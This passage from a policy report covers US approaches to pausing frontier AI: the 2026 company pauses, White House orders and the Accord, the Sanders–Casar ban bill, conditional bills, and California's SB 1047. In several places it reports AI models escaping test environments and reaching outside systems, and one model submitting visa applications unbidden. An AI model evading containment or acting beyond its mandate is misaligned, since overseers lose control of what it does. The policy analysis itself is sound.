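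Another objection to slowing down is that the United States would lose ground to China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the delay of up to five months in Lifland's model would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can also slow China, particularly through export controls on chips. On these figures, the United States could probably keep its lead under the pacing Amodei proposes, but not through the years of delay that Lifland considers necessary, unless China slowed down too.

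### Which structure do the companies' choices resemble?

Economists call what people show they want through their choices their revealed preference. The known pauses in 2026 had different immediate causes:

| Decision | Length | Immediate cause | Role of a published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends risky research jobs, July | Varied by job | Hugging Face incident | None |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer | The incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Partial |
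| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Until it had fixed and tested its defences; resumption announced on 23 October | Failure of containment | None |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Open-ended when announced | Concerns among safety researchers | None cited |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Safeguards below a new internal standard | None cited |

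These decisions look much more like conditional halts than a ban. In each case, development was allowed until somebody saw a problem, and the company intended to continue after dealing with it. But they were not conditional halt agreements, because no company was obliged to anyone else to pause, and only one of the decisions was clearly influenced by a published threshold. In August, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and both were still developing frontier models in November.

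The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop alone, although Anthropic had said it could no longer promise to do so. But they lasted only weeks, less than the few months that typically separate the leading American companies. They also served the companies' own needs, since a developer whose models escape its test systems has to fix those systems whether or not it cares about catastrophic risk. It remains unknown how a company would respond to a year-long halt or to a danger it could not repair.

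Incidents also prompted OpenAI to act more reliably than capability tests did. An escape from a test environment is harder to dismiss than an ambiguous test score, so an agreement could list such events among its triggers. But companies would then stop only after something had gone wrong, and Amodei worries that the next incident could involve models capable of far more damage.

Both companies now say they want governments to do more. Amodei's proposed law includes capability thresholds, and OpenAI promises to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The companies give up much less by making these statements than they would by pausing, but the statements suggest that both would accept a rule for stopping that also bound their rivals, provided they could continue development until it took effect.

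## How has the White House treated binding limits on AI since 2023?

Presidents Biden and Trump have both preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies to binding rules. None of the main White House orders and agreements since 2023 has required a company to stop training or releasing a model. The closest to a binding limit was a requirement that companies report very large training runs, which Biden imposed in October 2023 and Trump removed less than fifteen months later. Trump then resisted new oversight for more than a year before accepting voluntary tests of the most capable models in 2026.

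| Date | Step | Whom it bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Nobody | Models more powerful than any already released |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Developers, who had to report | 10²⁶ operations |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes that order | Nobody | None |
| February 2025 | Refusal to sign the Paris declaration | Nobody | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nobody | None |
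| September 2025, February 2026 | Rejection of global AI governance at the United Nations and in India | Nobody | None |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal agencies | None |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements | Nobody by law | None reported |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order on frontier models | Federal agencies | Classified; based on cyber capabilities |
| August 2026 | Voluntary testing framework | Nobody | Unpublished |
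| September 2026 | White House Accord | Six companies, "morally" | None |

### A duty to report

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test new models for serious risks before release, partly with outside testers, and protect the models' weights. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market. The companies did not promise to withhold a model if the test results were bad. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists these commitments among the "building blocks" of a safety framework that the United States already has.

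Biden went further that October with an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

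This is the only step in the table that put a legal duty on developers, and the duty was light. The main threshold was a hundred times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and probably higher than any model had reached in 2023, so at first the rule required almost nothing of developers. A company that crossed the threshold could keep training as long as it reported. Karnofsky later said he saw interest in reporting large training runs but almost none in limiting them, which describes this order well.

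### Trump rejects limits at home and abroad

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

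The administration refused to sign the Paris declaration, which was non-binding and named no threshold. Signing such a statement is the least demanding level of acceptance. The administration probably objected in part to the text's language about inclusion and international governance, so we can't infer much from its refusal about how it would treat a narrow agreement on dangerous capabilities.

In July 2025, the administration set out what it wanted instead in its AI Action Plan. The government's page about the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and lists three aims: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. At the start of *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".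 A country with that goal would find it hard to accept a ban that held all countries at the same level.

Yet the plan also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that Biden founded as the AI Safety Institute and Trump kept under a new name. The administration had thus accepted testing well before 2026, but it objected to giving anyone the power to act on the results.

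It opposed international control of AI more firmly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He repeated this at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that AI adoption should not be subject to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In the same speech he promoted American AI exports, with new financing to help other countries buy them. A treaty that capped training would restrict the AI systems that American companies could export.

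This hurts the prospects of any ban that needs a global inspectorate. The harm to an agreement between two countries is less clear, since a government can reject the United Nations as a regulator and still negotiate directly with a rival, as Reagan did over missiles.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI, and said that companies needed a central source of approval (Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*). No federal approval process existed at the time. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor whom Hendrix interviewed, had already predicted that the order would fail in court. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*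 (2026) has since proposed a national law, which Congress has not enacted.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The administration changed its position in 2026 mostly because of one model, Anthropic's Mythos. It could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems well enough to alarm Trump's technology advisers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their new models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under Biden. Officials could examine models under these agreements, but officials were not blocking releases.

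The administration had already acted more forcefully on 30 April, when, according to the law firm Jones Walker, it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use its models to find software flaws. Although the administration opposed licensing, it was evidently willing to stop a particular deployment it disliked.

Officials meanwhile drafted an executive order to make testing routine. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary reviews would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also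 lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), although Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was invited to the signing.

The details of the phone call come from anonymous officials, but they fit what Trump told reporters. He said he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" over China.

Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order without a public ceremony. The main difference was that the government's time with a model fell from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

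Nobody has given a full public account of why Trump changed his mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing between the cancellation and the signing, described pressure from two sources. A group inside the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. Outside the administration, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, a much stronger measure. Trump's falling poll ratings gave him a reason to listen. The shorter window presumably made the order more tolerable to the industry.

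The order's contents suggest that the White House was more worried about hacking than about a loss of human control. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, and most of the order concerns defending government networks and fixing software flaws. Mythos had made the danger of hacking concrete for officials who already had computer systems to protect. The order does not mention recursive self-improvement, the danger that most worries supporters of a ban.

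### A threshold with no duty to stop

The June order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides most of what the government would need to make a capability test trigger a halt. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide how much cyber capability makes a system a "covered frontier model".

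But the order gives nobody the power to stop a model, and a developer whose model crosses the government's own capability threshold has no duty to do anything. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

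PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls Trump's order "a full circle, completed in 17 months", which is too generous because Biden's reporting rule was compulsory. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) describes the order as a break with the past, while the law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes it as repeating the familiar position that excessive regulation must not stifle innovation. Both are partly right, because Trump accepted that the government could test AI but still refused to let it regulate AI.

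Jones Walker argues that the order lacks "the ability to say no", which separates oversight from observation. The firm also thinks that cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 shows that officials saw it only as harmful to competitiveness, never as a safeguard. This second claim is weaker. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and that it was unclear whether CAISI had the staff to spend 90 days on each. A shorter review could be a sensible response, though it was also what the order's opponents wanted.

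Some critics have the opposite worry, that the scheme is voluntary only in name. Just Security notes that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who might then have privileged access for an indefinite period before the public gets the model. If companies cooperate, officials could gain lasting control over the market without any licensing law. Biden's rule had at least been public, and by late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the planned vetting system had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

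### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the finished testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

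Most of what is known about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One of her sources said neither "state of the art" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt, and that would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

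Under one reported provision, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model during the review. This comes closer to a halt than anything else the administration has done. Companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and the provision could briefly slow that process, as Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is meant to do. But the limit would last 30 days at most, and a company could avoid it by not submitting the model.

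Secrecy also makes the threshold hard to trust. Anthropic redefined its research threshold in public, but outsiders could not tell if the NSA raised its own because a favoured company was about to reach it. It makes sense to classify the tests, which may describe how to attack real systems, but that doesn't justify classifying the procedure for applying them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it.

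### The White House Accord

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments, and several company leaders had called for a slowdown. Trump responded on 29 September by inviting the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

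Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists Trump's signature alongside those of six company leaders: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, were absent from the list. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control and audit:

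1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

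None of the four layers contains a duty to stop or sets a capability threshold. A company might have to pause a model to fix it, as OpenAI did that same month, but the company would decide. The Accord is weaker here than the Seoul text, whose signatories promised to halt development if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds. But the Accord calls for an outside auditor at every company, while the Seoul signatories only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part.

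The Accord has no legal force of its own. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the Accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, as it might for any other false claim.

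The Accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Its signatories read it differently from the outset. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress did turn the four layers into law, companies would have to submit to audits, but they still would not have to stop at any particular capability.

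### From promises to deadlines

The administration became somewhat more demanding in October. After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A task force normally has no legal power over private companies, so the instruction probably relied on their wish to stay on good terms with the White House. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the instruction is triggered by a model's behaviour. It requires companies to correct that behaviour but doesn't require a halt.

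Days later the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, so its answers should come around February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the Accord's signatories. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).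 Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The Seoul experience partly supports this, since a fixed date got ten of sixteen companies to publish a framework. It also suggests that companies will more readily hire an auditor on time than act on unwelcome findings.

The government's testers may not be fully independent either. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a future law let the centre's findings trigger a halt, a president who thought the halt would help China could pressure its testers.

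### Why the administration prefers voluntary limits

The reason Trump gives most often for opposing binding limits is the race with China, which explains why he objects to rules that slow only American companies. It does not explain why he abolished the duty to report training runs, since reporting takes little time. Nor does it explain why his officials reject the global bodies that might verify an international agreement, since such an agreement could in principle slow China as well.

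Economic growth is part of the explanation. Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it, Basu reports. He has also said that communities should oppose data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". To someone who believes this, a halt would mean giving up a lot of growth even if every country joined it.

The third reason is distrust of the people asking for rules. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and he repeated the charge against Amodei's plan a year later. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic was also about power. When the company resisted loosening its safeguards on military use, War Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", and lawsuits followed.

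Distrusting companies that ask for regulation is somewhat at odds with trusting them to regulate themselves. The position makes more sense if one believes that companies will write any formal rules to suit themselves and that the need to keep customers' trust restrains them better. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with companies over regulating them on the day of the Accord. But customers can punish only the failures they hear about, and the Accord lets a company keep its auditor's findings private.

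In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of this administration's policy on frontier AI, and events since then mostly support that view. Mythos led to voluntary tests, and the summer's escapes led to a voluntary accord. The exception is Project Glasswing, whose expansion officials blocked without a published threshold or a licensing law. The White House will apparently halt a deployment when it sees a threat to national security, but it has so far refused to commit to doing so in advance.

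## How have ban bills and conditional bills fared in the US Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a ban on superintelligence nor a law that would let the government halt a dangerous model, though members had proposed both. Two progressives wrote the ban bill. Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored several conditional bills, but the newest and strictest have very little Republican support.

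### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

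The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could work out a way to destroy or disempower humanity and then act on it. Developers would also have to pause work on any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

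The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. The ban is stricter than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence because it has no conditions for lifting it and would last until a later Congress repealed the law. Once the pause's end condition was met, companies could develop advanced AI short of superintelligence with the department's approval.

Under that condition, the pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, even if nobody had shown that advanced AI was safe. This could still take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A president could end the pause early by approving minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving jobs unfilled out of opposition to the department.

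The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The summary's definition could plausibly have made such a model illegal. The bill requires a system to surpass people, which answers part of the criticism that it would criminalise existing AI. The clause about disempowering humanity remains, and it is hard to see how a prosecutor would prove that a system had that ability before the system used it.

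Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

As in his August letter to the companies' leaders, Sanders presented the legislation as holding them to their own promises to stop, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The temporary pause is fairly close to what the companies promised, since it would end once rules were in place, but none of them promised never to build superintelligence.

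Apart from its sponsors, the bill's best-known supporters are AI company employees, who have no votes in Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders attended a conference on AI that month alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, who also has no vote in Congress.

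In March, Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

### Conditional bills before December

The conditional approach has a longer history in Congress. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit systems that exceed a set amount of computation to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A year later the bill had not had a vote. After the summer's escapes the two senators pressed their leaders for one, writing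 that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Some members proposed a narrower measure that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a House bill to do this, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar one. A switch makes it possible to stop a system but doesn't settle when anyone has to use it.

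The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026, went further. Its main provisions applied to large developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), these developers had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. The framework had to address catastrophic risk, which *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

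Such a law would have made it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework, which the Seoul commitments could not do. The July bill set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not write an empty one. It also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one used only inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

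LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republicans and two Democrats among the bill's sponsors. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* for focusing only on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models and sparing start-ups. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising proposal to date, partly because licensed private verifiers would judge whether each company's framework was adequate and Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

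### The three bills of December

Three conditional proposals were under discussion by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff (a California Democrat), and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

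| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | A new department | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
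| What stops a model | Superintelligence; during the pause, 10²⁵ operations of training | Evidence that it is dangerous | Lack of approval before release | Failure to meet government standards, or a serious and immediate danger |
| Who decides | The new department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |

The bills differ most when nobody can show whether a model is dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the company could probably go ahead. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, so the company could not release the model until the regulator approved it. This puts the burden of proof for releases on the company, as a ban would, although the company could apparently go on training the model and using it internally. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's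 current approach, but that understates the change, because companies can currently refuse to submit a model.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to answering Oliver Habryka's doubt that anyone could connect a capability test to a policy process. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But the draft would leave the hardest part of Habryka's problem, writing the standard, to an agency rather than Congress.

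It is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into frontier models, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI effectively ban fully automated AI research. A regulator could therefore use a conditional law to impose something much like a ban on one activity without Congress voting for a ban.

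But most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Dario Amodei expected AI agents to become capable of enormous damage. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, however. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as "targeted" authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

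All three bills would place the decision in a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A Commerce Secretary who shared that view might never use their legal power to stop a model. The Sanders and Casar bill depends less on officials' judgement of the danger, at least at the start, because its pause would apply to every system above the computation limit.

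### State laws and the price of Republican support

The clearest vote on AI regulation in recent years was about who may regulate AI, not about halting a model. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, and the House passed the bill with that provision in May. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the proposal would have replaced the states' AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing".

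Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and some opponents mainly wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or musicians' rights. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones, but very weak evidence about how many senators would vote to stop a frontier developer.

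Lawmakers still used federal pre-emption of state AI laws as a bargaining tool. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and his July bill with Trahan would have barred states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Senate negotiators worked on a similar trade in September. Their draft imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overrode state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

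Safety groups disliked the trade. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the bill's pre-emption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. On 16 September it joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further (ARI (2026)). The letter called these measures a minimum and did not ask for a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, also signed it, so even the leading campaigners for prohibition were willing to back conditional rules in Congress.

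None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But the FRONTIER Act no longer has support from both parties, apparently as a result. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Some of the Republican support in July was probably for a single national rulebook, with the power to halt a model as the concession. Counting the July bill's sponsors would therefore overstate how many Republicans wanted that power for its own sake.

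Maloy, a Utah Republican, is a partial exception. She backs the SAFE AI draft, the strictest of the three, partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. Her support suggests that some conservatives can accept strong federal powers if their states keep their own powers. But she is only one member, and backing a discussion draft commits her to less than voting for a bill would.

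### What the companies would accept

No leading developer appears to have backed the Sanders and Casar bill. The best evidence of what conditional law a developer would accept is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico obtained in October. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

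Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay these evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

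The numbers match those in the July FRONTIER Act, but the word "imminent" makes the trigger much harder to meet. A model that could automate AI research might be the most dangerous ever built without putting 50 people at imminent risk, and under this draft the government could not intervene until something had started to go wrong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei publicly proposed a considerably tougher law, so the draft may no longer represent the company's position.

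When Obernolte and Trahan circulated an early version of their bill in June, others in the industry attacked its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Developers seem willing to accept a law that could halt their work in an emergency, but they argue over how bad the emergency must be and how closely outsiders may check for signs of one.

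### Why none of the bills has passed

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan still listed the July FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The conditional bills had drawn more attention than the ban because they had bipartisan sponsors, but the full House had not voted on them.

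Ban bills and conditional bills face mostly the same obstacles. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated in September that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Senators in both parties told the Associated Press that month that they expected no movement. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Hugging Face incident led to stricter bills but evidently wasn't enough to force a vote.

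Every bill still pending will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help the conditional bills most, since Democrats lead all three and will decide which bills get hearings. The Sanders and Casar bill may also get a hearing, but its sponsors would first have to win over the many Democrats who have backed only milder measures or none. Any bill that passed both chambers would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

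## What have California, New York, Illinois and the European Union made law?

While Congress debated, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union made safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, a legal requirement. The state laws make the largest developers publish a framework and follow it, but they don't let officials stop a model. The EU's AI Act does, though only for models on the European market. None of the four has banned superintelligence.

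The California and New York legislatures originally passed stricter bills, which forbade developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In both states, the governor got rid of that rule.

### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown.

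After training the model, the developer could not release it, or use it for much beyond testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

This was a conditional halt that relied on a legal standard instead of a capability test. The developer would judge the risk first, but the state's attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) if a developer failed to take reasonable care. The law firm Foley, apparently describing an earlier draft, listed shutting down and deleting a model among the orders a court could make. Courts already apply "reasonable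 care" in negligence cases, so the bill at least partly answered Habryka's question about who would judge that a model was too dangerous. It is less clear that a court could have ruled in time.

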